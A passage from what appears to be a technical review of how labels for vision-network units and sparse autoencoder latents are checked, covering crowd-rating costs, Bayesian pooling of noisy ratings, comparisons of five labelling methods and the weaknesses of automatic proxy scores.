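Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of images, so matching the drop from 68% to 9% with random sampling would take more than 50 times as many images. Where SigLIP is close to guessing, selection gives almost no benefit. The 13-fold average is therefore a poor guide for textures, medical signs or anything else that SigLIP recognises badly, and a team studying those should expect to need many more images.

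Replacing SigLIP with an older or newer model makes little difference. The error was about 5% higher with CLIP and about 2% lower with SigLIP 2. If no suitable model exists, a researcher can select images by the square of the unit's rescaled activation alone. This worked much better than random sampling, though not as well as using SigLIP.

### Pooling ratings that are often wrong

The researchers estimate that the raters get about 23% of their judgements wrong. This would be tolerable for common concepts, but it is disastrous for rare ones. The probing set in the study was ImageNet's validation set, which has 50 images for each of its 1,000 classes. If one rater looked for a single class in all 50,000 images, the expected marks would be:

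- correct marks: 0.77 × 50 ≈ 39
- false marks: 0.23 × 49,950 ≈ 11,500

Take a unit that is equally active on exactly those 50 images and inactive on all others. Its correlation with the class is 1, but its correlation with this rater's marks is only 0.04. Using the majority verdict of three raters reduces the false marks to about 6,700, and raises the correlation only to 0.07. (Real raters probably make fewer mistakes on pictures that look nothing like the concept, so this is a pessimistic case.)

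Selecting images doesn't remove the problem of false marks. In the lamp example, one false mark on an image with a weight of 5 adds as much to the estimated number of lamps as about 100 correct marks. In a simulation with 23% errors, pooling alone took 25 times as many ratings as pooling and selection together to reach the same accuracy, and using neither took 40 times as many.

The study's pooling method treats the ratings as evidence and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the concept is really there. If $y$ out of $m$ raters tick the image, $\eta$ is the error rate and $\pi$ is the probability before anyone has looked (the *prior*), the result is

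$$P = \frac{\pi(1-\eta)^{y}\,\eta^{m-y}}{\pi(1-\eta)^{y}\,\eta^{m-y} + (1-\pi)\,\eta^{y}(1-\eta)^{m-y}}$$

With an error rate of 23%, each "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.77/0.23, or about 3.3, and each "no" divides them by the same number. The researchers tried two kinds of prior. The *uniform prior* is 0.05 for every image, and the *SigLIP prior* is SigLIP's own estimate for that image. For three raters, the formula gives:

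| "Yes" votes out of three | Majority vote | Prior of 0.05 | Prior of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.97 |

A majority vote treats a concept as certainly present if it gets two ticks out of three. With a prior of 0.05, two ticks give only a 15% chance that the concept is present, because false ticks on the many images without it outnumber true ticks on the few images with it. If SigLIP gives a prior near 0.5, two ticks make the concept fairly likely to be present.

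Uniform priors from 0.02 to 0.2 all worked well, probably because changing the prior mostly rescales all the probabilities together, which doesn't affect correlation.

The assumption of a single error rate is more questionable. The researchers also tried letting the rate vary from image to image, but this did slightly worse, perhaps because even nine ratings per image are too few to estimate a separate rate for each. Both versions assume that raters are as likely to miss a concept as to tick one that is absent. Suppose instead that raters overlook 40% of lamps but tick only 5% of images without one. A "yes" then multiplies the odds of a lamp by 12, while a "no" reduces them only to 42% of their previous value. With a prior of 0.05, two ticks out of three would mean a 76% chance of a lamp, compared with 15% under a single error rate.

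*A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* (2026) deals with this case in inspection work, where the rarest labels often matter most. Its model estimates the difficulty of each item and each rater's accuracy on the common and rare classes separately, and it consistently found the largest share of the rare cases. *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) found that similar models were better than majority voting for annotating text. A team checking units could use such models, but would need enough ratings from each person to estimate that person's accuracy.

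All these calculations also assume that raters make errors independently. If a picture of a candle looks like a lamp at a glance, all three raters may tick it, and the formula will overestimate the chance that it shows a lamp. Adding more raters from the same crowd wouldn't fix this.

Better raters would help. On ten test units, the crowd's agreement was 0.40 and that of three of the study's authors was 0.77, measured by Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In the main study the crowd's agreement was lower, at 0.27 for one network and 0.19 for the other. Careless raters are only part of the explanation, since some labels were impossible to look for, such as the "Undetermined Selectivity" that MAIA sometimes returned.

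Raters already needed at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98% to take part, so it may be unrealistic to expect much more from them at one second per image. Because the test treated ImageNet's labels as correct, the 23% also includes some cases where the rater was right and the label was wrong or ambiguous.

### How to divide a budget

A budget of $2.16 per label buys 540 ratings, enough for one rater to check each of 540 images, three raters to check each of 180, or nine to check each of 60. In a Mechanical Turk trial with ten units, 600 images per unit and nine raters per image, the researchers found that it was best to spend small budgets on more images with few raters each, and to use more raters per image when the budget was larger. At around $2.20 per label, three raters per image was among the best choices for both kinds of prior.

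The expected error in a unit's correlation was then about 25% with the uniform prior and 20% with the SigLIP prior. If the true correlation is 0.20, a 20% error is 0.04. This is too imprecise for ranking similar units, but fine for comparing averages over a hundred units.

The same trial gave a rough guide to when people are worth paying for:

- With fewer than 100 ratings per label ($0.40), SigLIP's estimates alone are more accurate than anything that uses the ratings.
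- Between 100 and 1,000 ratings, human ratings combined with a SigLIP prior do best.
- Above 1,000 ratings ($4), human ratings with a uniform prior do best.

Human ratings with a uniform prior needed about 800 ratings per label to match SigLIP alone. The main study used only 540, so its purely human scores are probably slightly less accurate than SigLIP's, which would have cost almost nothing. But the figure of 800 comes from a trial on ImageNet classes with little ambiguity, which suit SigLIP unusually well. For concepts that SigLIP handles badly, human ratings should become worthwhile at a much lower number per label.

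### Five labelling methods on two networks

The researchers used this design to compare five methods on 100 random units from a late layer of a ResNet-50 and 100 from the last layer of a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, both trained on ImageNet. The comparison covered 1,000 unit-label pairs and took 540,000 ratings and about 150 hours of work. They chose the five methods using an automatic comparison based on SigLIP, in which Network Dissection and MILAN did poorly. They also limited Linear Explanations, which describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, to a single concept so that its labels wouldn't be longer than those of the other methods.

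These are the average correlations:

| Method | ResNet-50, uniform prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT, uniform prior | ViT, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

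With the SigLIP prior, the average correlations over both networks range from 0.10 for Describe-and-Dissect to 0.21 for Linear Explanations, with CLIP-Dissect second at 0.15. Even a correlation of 0.21 means that the label accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the unit's activation. Rating errors lower these scores, so the labels may be somewhat better than they appear, but they clearly leave much of an average unit's activation unexplained.

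Several units in the vision transformer did much better than average, with correlations above 0.5, including one that seems to respond only to ibexes and mountain goats. The researchers saw nothing comparable in the ResNet-50, where one unit responds to both trains and invertebrates.

The two methods built on generative models, Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA, did no better than methods that pick a word from a list. The researchers give two reasons. The generative methods focus on the images that activate a unit most, so their descriptions are often too specific to fit the rest of its range. Their quality also varies more. MAIA produced the best label for one unit, "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature", but missed the concept completely for others. Of the five methods, only Oikarinen and Weng's Linear Explanations is designed to fit its label to the whole range of activations, which is also what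 the study measures.

The result for generative models is partly out of date. The study ran Describe-and-Dissect with Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, and MAIA with a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. Current models are far stronger and would presumably produce fewer useless labels. But a stronger model given only the top exemplars would still have no information about what the unit does at lower activations.

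Linear Explanations' lead may also be overstated, because it uses SigLIP to choose its labels and the SigLIP prior then affects how those labels are scored. If SigLIP tends to give a high probability of snow to any picture with a white background, Linear Explanations might label a white-background unit "snow", and the prior would then raise the estimated probability that those pictures show snow. With one tick out of three, a picture to which SigLIP gives a 50% chance of snow ends up at 0.23, compared with 0.015 under the uniform prior. The prior came from a different version of SigLIP than the labels did, but the two versions may well share this tendency.

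With the uniform prior, which avoids this problem, most of Linear Explanations' lead over CLIP-Dissect disappears. Averaged over both networks, Linear Explanations scores 0.114 and CLIP-Dissect 0.098, compared with 0.213 and 0.146 with the SigLIP prior. The difference between the two is no longer statistically significant for either network (p = 0.06 for the ResNet-50 and 0.43 for the transformer), although the differences between Linear Explanations and the other three methods still are. The significance test treated the methods' scores as independent samples. Since every method labelled the same units, comparing the scores unit by unit would probably have been more sensitive.

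Another experiment in *Beyond Top Activations* tested the labels without using SigLIP to score them. For each class in three other image collections, the researchers looked for the ResNet-50 unit whose label was closest in meaning to the class name, then measured how well that unit's activation picked out the class. The average AUCs were:

| Classes from | Linear Explanations | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | Describe-and-Dissect |
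|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.787 | 0.763 | 0.751 | 0.697 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.733 | 0.723 |
| Places365 | 0.727 | 0.726 | 0.679 | 0.692 |

Linear Explanations came first each time, but only narrowly on Places365, a collection of scenes. It is probably the best of the five for units like these, though by a smaller margin than in the SigLIP-based scores. Oikarinen and Weng developed the top two methods, although they also co-wrote Describe-and-Dissect.

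The ranking may not carry over to other kinds of units. The researchers expect Network Dissection to do better on early layers and on networks trained to recognise scenes, because its image collection suits them. They think generative models might do better on the latents of sparse autoencoders, whose strongest activations describe them more completely. They also point out that lay raters may favour simple labels, since a rater who doesn't know what a komondor is can't pick out the images that show one.

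### Thousands of latents

Checking a few hundred units is easy at $2.16 and nine minutes of rating time per label, but current models have many more. *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (2026) lists the widths of common vision models, from 384 for the smallest DINOv3 to 4,096 for the largest. Autoencoders multiply these numbers. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) uses autoencoders with 6,144 latents for a single layer of DINOv2 or SigLIP. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues trained autoencoders with 7,680 latents for each of five vision models. Autoencoders for language models can have millions of latents, which Paulo, Mallen and colleagues consider too many for people to interpret one by one (*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*).

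| Labels to check | Number | Cost | Rating time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer of a ResNet-50 | 2,048 | $4,400 | 310 hours |
| Output of the largest DINOv3 | 4,096 | $8,800 | 610 hours |
| Autoencoder for one layer of DINOv2 | 6,144 | $13,300 | 920 hours |
| One of Colin and colleagues' larger autoencoders | 7,680 | $16,600 | 1,150 hours |
| Autoencoder with a million latents | 1,000,000 | $2.2 million | 150,000 hours |

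A well-funded team could afford any of these except the last, but it would have to pay again for every layer and every new model. Retraining an autoencoder from a different random start also produces new latents, which the old labels may not fit. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* trained five autoencoders in each setting, and checking all 30,720 latents in one setting would cost about $66,000.

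Checking a label can also cost more than producing it. MAIA's labels cost about $0.65 each for the ResNet-50 and $1.16 for the transformer, and CLIP-Dissect's cost almost nothing. The gap is wider for specialist images, because lay raters can't judge them. If one radiologist charges $150 an hour and spends ten seconds on each of 180 scans, checking one label costs $75.

Human checking costs less when it covers only the latents that matter for a particular purpose. Colin and colleagues selected the latents that contributed most to a classifier's predictions on a shared set of images and left out those active on most inputs. This reduced thousands of latents per model to between 545 and 1,305.

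### Auditing a random sample

A researcher who only wants to know how good a set of machine labels is overall can check a random sample. If raters accept 65 out of 100 labels, the 95% interval for the whole set is

$$0.65 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{100}} \approx 0.65 \pm 0.09$$

or roughly 56% to 74%. This holds for a set of 6,000 labels as well as for a set of a million, because precision depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the set. Checking 400 labels would narrow the interval to about 60–70%. A full check of 100 labels with 540 ratings each costs $216. Asking three raters to spend half a minute on each unit's exemplars would cost about $36 at the same rates, but it would test only whether the label fits the strongest activations.

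The researcher has to sample from all the units, including those the method failed to name, and shouldn't replace awkward cases with easier ones. In GAN Dissection, the acceptance rate fell from 97% to 74% when the count included units that people could name but the program couldn't.

An acceptance rate also includes the raters' mistakes. To correct for these, the researcher can mix in some labels that are known to be right and some picked at random, without telling the raters. If raters accept a share $t$ of the right labels, a share $f$ of the random ones and a share $A$ of the labels under audit, the share that is really good is about

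$$\frac{A - f}{t - f}$$

Suppose raters accept 90% of the right labels and 30% of the random ones. An acceptance rate of 65% then means that about 58% of the labels are good, and the interval widens to 43–74%. With only a few planted labels of each kind, the true uncertainty is larger, because $t$ and $f$ are also estimates. Random labels are also easy to reject, and raters who reject "trombone" for a lamp unit may still accept "bedside table".

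It is risky to assume a value for $f$ instead of measuring it. Colin and colleagues showed this with Zimmermann and colleagues' two-choice task, in which people pick the image that strongly activates a unit. They replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of the ranking, which give almost no information about the unit. Accuracy should then have been 50%, but it was 60% for a ResNet-50 and 53% for a vision transformer, apparently because people used the least activating images to rule out one option. In the original study, the ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%. Subtracting the measured baselines reverses the order, leaving 23 points for the ResNet-50 and 27 for the transformer.

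People's confidence can't replace such controls. Colin and colleagues asked people to describe latents from six models and to point out where each latent would respond in a new image. People were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's latents, but they did second worst at describing those latents and worst at pointing out where they would respond.

These more demanding tasks also cost more. Participants received $2.95 for 10 to 13 minutes, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed more than two of six practice trials, missed any of four attention checks or took an unusual amount of time. This left 377 of about 440 people, with about 13,400 responses. Each usable response cost roughly 10 cents before fees, about 25 times the price of a tick on Mechanical Turk.

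When the budget is fixed, it is usually better to check more labels than to check each one more thoroughly. Colin and colleagues tested this with judgements on 80 DINOv2 neurons, whose average score was 0.556. They repeatedly drew smaller samples from the data and recorded how much the average varied:

| Design | Spread of the average |
|---|---|
| 10 neurons, all their data | 0.029 |
| 30 neurons, all their data | 0.014 |
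| 60 neurons, all their data | 0.006 |
| 80 neurons, one image and one trial each | 0.038 |
| 80 neurons, one image and ten trials each | 0.028 |
| 80 neurons, ten images and one trial each | 0.008 |

Ten trials on a single image were less useful than one trial on each of ten images. The spread for 60 neurons is misleadingly small because the sample includes most of the 80 neurons. In a network with thousands of neurons, a sample of 60 would have a spread of about 0.013. More trials on the same 80 neurons can't reduce the spread below about 0.011, because another 80 neurons would have given a different average.

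This audit gives an average and doesn't identify the bad labels. A researcher can narrow down where they are by first dividing the labels into groups, for example by the score the labelling method gave them. Suppose raters accept 45 of 50 labels from the higher-scoring half and 20 of 50 from the lower-scoring half. The overall rate is still 65%, but the intervals are about 79–96% for the first group and 28–54% for the second, so it would be sensible to use only the first group or to relabel the second. If a conclusion depends on one particular unit, that unit's label needs its own check. This costs about $4 for 1,000 ratings, which is enough to rely on human judgements without SigLIP.

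## Scores that stand in for human judges

At $2.16 per label, researchers can afford to have people check a few thousand units but not a million, so they have built automatic scores to use in place of human raters. Some scores estimate whether a unit is understandable at all, without needing a label, and others test a particular label. How far to trust a score depends on how closely it matches human judgments, and the evidence for that varies a lot.

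### Predicting which units people will understand

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel published more than 130,000 responses to their two-choice task, partly so that others could learn to predict them. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) did this in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* by replacing the participant with DreamSim, a model trained to match human judgements of how similar two pictures look.

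The *Machine Interpretability Score* picks which of two new images strongly activates the unit, as people did, by comparing each one with the reference images. Let $s^+(q)$ be the average similarity of a new image $q$ to the strongly activating images, and $s^-(q)$ its average similarity to the least activating ones. If $q^+$ is the right answer and $q^-$ the wrong one, the probability of choosing correctly is

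$$p = \sigma\left(\frac{[s^+(q^+) - s^-(q^+)] - [s^+(q^-) - s^-(q^-)]}{\tau}\right)$$

The score is the average of $p$ over 20 such choices. The constant $\tau$ is the only fitted number, and the researchers chose it using 5% of the units that people had judged. (The paper gives a constant of 0.16 and multiplies by it. That would keep every score below 0.66, far under the reported values, so the calculation presumably divides by it.)

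Suppose a photograph of a lamp has a similarity of 0.50 to a lamp channel's exemplars and 0.25 to its least activating images, and a photograph of a beach has similarities of 0.25 and 0.35. Then $p = \sigma(0.35/0.16) \approx 0.90$.

The score's correlation with human accuracy was 0.80 across the 767 units that people had judged. Only about 30 people had judged each unit, so the human figures are noisy, and the researchers estimate that the highest possible correlation is about 0.82. They then tested the score's predictions on units that nobody had judged. They picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring of these units in each of two networks, and recruited 236 people to judge them. People were most accurate on the high-scoring units and least accurate on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between. The correlation was 0.85, although choosing extreme units makes a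 high correlation easier to reach.

Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models, which took less than an hour per model on one graphics card. They estimate that a human study of that size would cost over a billion dollars. Model averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. Better ImageNet classifiers tended to score lower (a correlation of about −0.5).

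A high score means a unit's strongly activating images are recognisably alike. It doesn't identify what they share, so it can't help anyone choose between "lamps" and "warm light". The score also has a flaw that Colin and colleagues found in the human task, where people can use the least activating images to rule out one option. If the exemplars were useless, and both the lamp and the beach had a similarity of 0.25 to them, the formula would still give $\sigma(0.10/0.16) \approx 0.65$.

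### Measuring how alike a latent's images are

For the latents of sparse autoencoders, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed the *Monosemanticity Score*. It compares every pair of images in a large set and gives more weight to pairs in which both images activate the latent:

$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m}$$

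Here $a_n$ is the latent's activation on image $n$, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and $s_{nm}$ is the similarity of images $n$ and $m$, computed with DINOv2, another vision model. The score doesn't require choosing how many exemplars to use.

To test the score, the researchers showed people two sets of images and asked which set was more focused on a single thing. The study had 1,000 questions and 71 participants, with three answers per question. The majority agreed with the score 82.8% of the time. Agreement was 100% when the two latents' scores differed by 0.8 to 0.9, but only 56.6%, little better than chance, when they differed by less than 0.1. The researchers spread the differences evenly between 0 and 0.9, and the 82.8% depends on that mix.

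The best neurons in the CLIP layers studied scored 0.01, while the best latents scored between 0.57 and 1.00. Some of this gap may reflect how often a unit is active. Suppose 1,000 of 50,000 images show lamps, two lamp images have a similarity of 0.6, and all other pairs have a similarity of 0.01. A latent with an activation of 1 for lamps and 0 for everything else scores 0.60. A neuron with a rescaled activation of 1 for lamps and 0.5 for everything else separates lamps from other images just as cleanly, but it scores 0.011 because over a billion other pairs outweigh the lamp pairs. Neurons that take both positive and negative values often have rescaled activations well above zero for unrelated images, since rescaling moves zero towards the middle of the range.

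A perfect score can also mean very little. A latent that is active only on two copies of the same photograph would score 1.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) introduces related measures of how clear a unit's theme is and whether its exemplars have several distinct themes. Its user studies compared these measures with human perception.

### Testing a label on generated images

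Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, score the label itself. Their method works as follows:

1. Give the label to an image generator and make a set of pictures, such as 50 pictures of lamps.
2. Run these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs through the network, and record the unit's mean activation on each.
3. Compare the two groups, using either AUC or the difference between their means divided by the standard deviation of the control group.

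If the control photographs have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the generated lamps have a mean of 2.2, the second measure is 4.

The validation used output units instead of human ratings. For a ResNet18, the correct class names had an average AUC of 0.98 and scored 6.46 on the second measure, compared with 0.47 and −0.11 for random class names. The validation also tested whether generated pictures affect the network much as photographs do. Generated pictures of a class activated its output unit slightly more than real photographs did, but the two distributions of activations overlapped heavily.

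These checks show that the score can reject a random label, which is easy, but not whether it can reject one that is nearly right. If a unit responds to lamps and mushrooms, the label "lamps" will get an almost perfect AUC, because generated lamps activate the unit more than nearly all the control photographs do. AUC and differences in mean activation were also among the scores that failed the tests in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*.

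The score also depends on the wording of the prompt given to the image generator. Kopf and colleagues found that asking for a close-up works well for objects, while "photo of" works better for scenes. A good label for a unit that detects scenes could therefore score badly if the prompt asks for close-ups.

### Letting SigLIP do the rating

A more direct substitute for human judges is to have SigLIP estimate whether the named concept is present in each image, then correlate these estimates with the unit's activation. This method covers the whole activation range, and correlation passed the tests that AUC failed.

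In the first version of their crowd study, Oikarinen and colleagues reported both SigLIP scores and human scores. SigLIP guided the choice of images, but the human scores below use the uniform prior, so SigLIP didn't affect how the ratings were pooled. For most methods, the SigLIP averages also cover far more units than the 100 per network that people rated.

| Method | ResNet-50, SigLIP | ResNet-50, people | ViT, SigLIP | ViT, people |
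|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.297 | 0.151 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.150 | 0.185 | 0.123 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.126 | 0.134 | 0.077 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.158 | 0.105 | 0.067 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.122 | 0.150 | 0.094 |

For the vision transformer, SigLIP and the raters ranked the five methods in the same order. For the ResNet-50, Describe-and-Dissect moves from fourth place to second between the two rankings. The researchers took the broad agreement as a sign that SigLIP's scores are reliable. The agreement was less exact in the revised study, which used three times as many ratings per label. Raters then placed MAIA last for the transformer, while SigLIP had placed it third, although the human scores for the bottom three methods were very close.

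Even if SigLIP and human judges ranked the methods identically, that would be weak evidence that SigLIP scores single labels accurately, because averaging over many labels cancels most of the random error. Suppose SigLIP's score for a single label is typically off by 0.10. The average over 100 labels would be off by only about 0.01, so SigLIP would almost always correctly rank two methods whose true averages differ by 0.05. It would correctly rank two single labels whose true scores differ by the same amount only about 64% of the time.

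Similarly, Zimmermann and colleagues tested the Machine Interpretability Score with LPIPS, an older similarity measure, in place of DreamSim. The score's correlation with human judgments stayed at 0.98 for whole-model averages but fell from 0.80 to about 0.5 for single units. Anyone who had looked only at the ranking of models would have thought the two versions equally good.

### Predicting activations from captions

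Language model researchers also have an automated substitute for human raters. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) recounts that in 2023 OpenAI introduced a method that scores a written explanation of a unit by having GPT-4 use it to simulate the unit's activations. The research group EleutherAI later made this kind of scoring about 150 times cheaper, partly by using open models.

Chiaburu and colleagues adapted OpenAI's method to images and called the result the *autointerpretability score*. A language model can't see the pictures, so it works from captions:

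1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the activations for small patches of each image.
2. Divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid and have LLaVA, a vision-language model, describe the texture, shapes and colours in each of the 16 cells.
3. Take ten images that strongly activate a latent. For five of them, give a language model the captions and the activation in each cell, on a scale from 0 to 10, and ask what the latent responds to.
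4. Give a language model this explanation and the captions for the other five images and five random ones. Ask it to predict the activation in all 160 cells.
5. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

The researchers used Google's Gemma models both to explain and to predict. They tested all 27 combinations of three autoencoder types, three vision models and three image collections, and usually scored 200 of the 12,288 latents in each. The average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43.

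The explanation that one latent responds to green vegetation scored 0.76. Among the cells used to write that explanation, the latent's activation was 6 on a leaf and 5 on grass, but it was also 6 on a cell captioned as blue sky with white clouds. Either the caption left out some vegetation or the explanation left out part of what activates the latent. The score doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, and few people would investigate an explanation that scored this high.

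As a control, the researchers shuffled the captions between cells. The average score in one setting fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the predictions depend on the captions. But captioning loses a lot of information, and the explanations were full of generic words. A low score could therefore result from the latent, the captions or either use of the language model. The researchers note that newer vision-language models could process the images directly.

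The researchers checked the score against people using the predictions of the 16 participants they had kept in their study of the branch and water latents. They scored each image twice, once from Gemma's predictions and once as an average over the participants. The two scores had a correlation of 0.62 across 14 images (95% interval 0.13 to 0.87). Gemma also predicted the activations better than the average participant, with 0.66 against 0.51 for branches and 0.88 against 0.63 for water.

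The study is encouraging but small, and it compares images rather than latents. It suggests that the images that were hard for Gemma were also hard for people. With only two latents, it can't show whether people understand high-scoring latents more easily than low-scoring ones, which is how researchers would want to use the score. Part of the correlation may be due to both Gemma and the participants doing better on water.

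### Why the scores disagree

Chiaburu and colleagues also calculated six established measures for the same 27 combinations, including sparsity, reconstruction quality and the Monosemanticity Score. Of the 21 pairs among the seven measures, only three had a correlation above 0.6 or below −0.6. All three involved the structure of the autoencoder, and two of these correlations were in the opposite direction to what theory predicts.

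None of the measures correlated strongly with the autointerpretability score. The paper's averages imply a correlation of about −0.33 with the Monosemanticity Score and about 0.22 with reconstruction quality. The researchers conclude that no single measure of this kind is enough to verify that latents are interpretable.

That conclusion may well be right, but the comparison with the Monosemanticity Score has a problem. Their version of the formula divides by the number of image pairs, while the original by Pach and colleagues divides by the total weight of the pairs. For the two lamp detectors in the earlier example, this reverses the result:

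| Unit | Original formula | Chiaburu and colleagues' version |
|---|---|---|
| Latent: 1 for lamps, 0 for everything else | 0.60 | 0.0002 |
| Neuron: 1 for lamps, 0.5 for everything else | 0.011 | 0.0028 |

The second version gives higher scores to units that are active on many images. This matches the published results, where autoencoders with about half of their latents active scored highest for every vision model and image collection, followed by those with 20% active and then those with under 1%. This effect could also explain why the neurons of DINOv2 scored higher than the latents on this measure, and it probably explains the low scores, which the researchers compare with the much higher ones in the original paper.

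The correlations also compare averages over whole autoencoders. Two scores could disagree about which autoencoder is best and still agree fairly well about which latents within each autoencoder are clear, or the reverse. A better test would use the original formulas to calculate both scores for a few hundred latents that people have also judged.

### One family of models in several roles

Comparing scores with human judgements matters most when related models both produce and judge the labels. Suppose a latent in SigLIP's image encoder is active on 100 pictures, 60 of lamps and 40 of shop signs with the word "lamp" on them. If SigLIP treats the written word as a lamp, it will label the latent "lamps" and then detect a lamp in all 100 pictures. The measured precision will be 100%, although a person would put it at 60%. The results alone would not reveal the error, because the same confusion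 produced the latent, the label and the score.

Several studies come close to this arrangement. Linear Explanations used SigLIP to choose its labels, and it did best of the methods scored with SigLIP. Gemma wrote explanations and then predicted activations from them, so it could do well with a vague phrase if it used the phrase the same way both times. The labelling method in *LINE* (2026) generates images of candidate concepts, and CoSy does much the same when it scores the final labels. If image generators nearly always draw a lamp switched on, both steps will favour "lamp" for a unit that responds to the glow.

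Pach and colleagues sensibly used DINOv2 to judge latents from CLIP. In another experiment, however, they forced CLIP latents on inside a vision-language model and used CLIP to measure how well its one-word answers fitted the latents' exemplars. With a white image as input, this raised the average similarity from 0.212 to 0.259. This is reasonable evidence that the latents affect the answers, but a score computed with CLIP would not reveal CLIP's own errors.

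A second model is useful as a judge only if it makes different mistakes from the first, and models trained on similar pictures and captions from the internet may share many mistakes. Researchers can at least check whether the choice of judge changes the result. Colin and colleagues used CLIP to score how well people's descriptions fitted the exemplars of latents from six models, one of which was CLIP. Scores from six other encoders correlated with the original ones at 0.74 to 0.94. The CLIP scores also showed no obvious bias towards CLIP's own latents, since both supervised models scored higher. For labels written by a model, the equivalent check is to have people rate a random sample and see whether the automatic score is too high for particular kinds of concept, such as textures or written words.

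### What random features score

A score also needs a baseline, because units in an untrained network can look meaningful. Zimmermann and colleagues found that an untrained ResNet-50 has an average Machine Interpretability Score above chance. Its units depend heavily on colour, so their exemplars look alike. After one pass through the training data, the average rose to about 0.93. It then fell for the rest of training while the network's accuracy improved, possibly because simple detectors for colours and shapes gave way to more complex ones.

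Random features therefore score lower than trained ones on this measure, but high enough that trained features should be compared with them rather than with chance. If trained features averaged 0.90 and random ones 0.70, training would account for only 0.20 of the score, even though the trained average would be 0.40 above the chance level of 0.50.

Other tests give random features less credit. Untrained autoencoders scored close to zero, for example, on Klotz and colleagues' edited images.

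Pach and colleagues used the network's own neurons as the baseline, which shows whether the autoencoder's latents score higher than the neurons do. But as the lamp example shows, a latent can score higher just because it is active less often. Random latents that are active as often as the trained ones would be a stricter baseline.

Chiaburu and colleagues also used neurons as a baseline. In the last layer of DINOv2, the average autointerpretability score was 0.35 for latents and 0.28 for neurons. In an early layer, both averaged about 0.30, but 181 neurons there had no score because their predicted and true activations were all zero. If the researchers tested 200 neurons, as they usually did, the neuron average for that layer comes from only 19.

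Zimmermann and colleagues hope that others will train networks to be interpretable by optimising a version of their score, but warn that such networks could score highly and still be hard to understand. The untrained ResNet-50 suggests that a network could do this by devoting more units to plain colours, which are easy to recognise but explain little about how the network tells a lamp from a mushroom.
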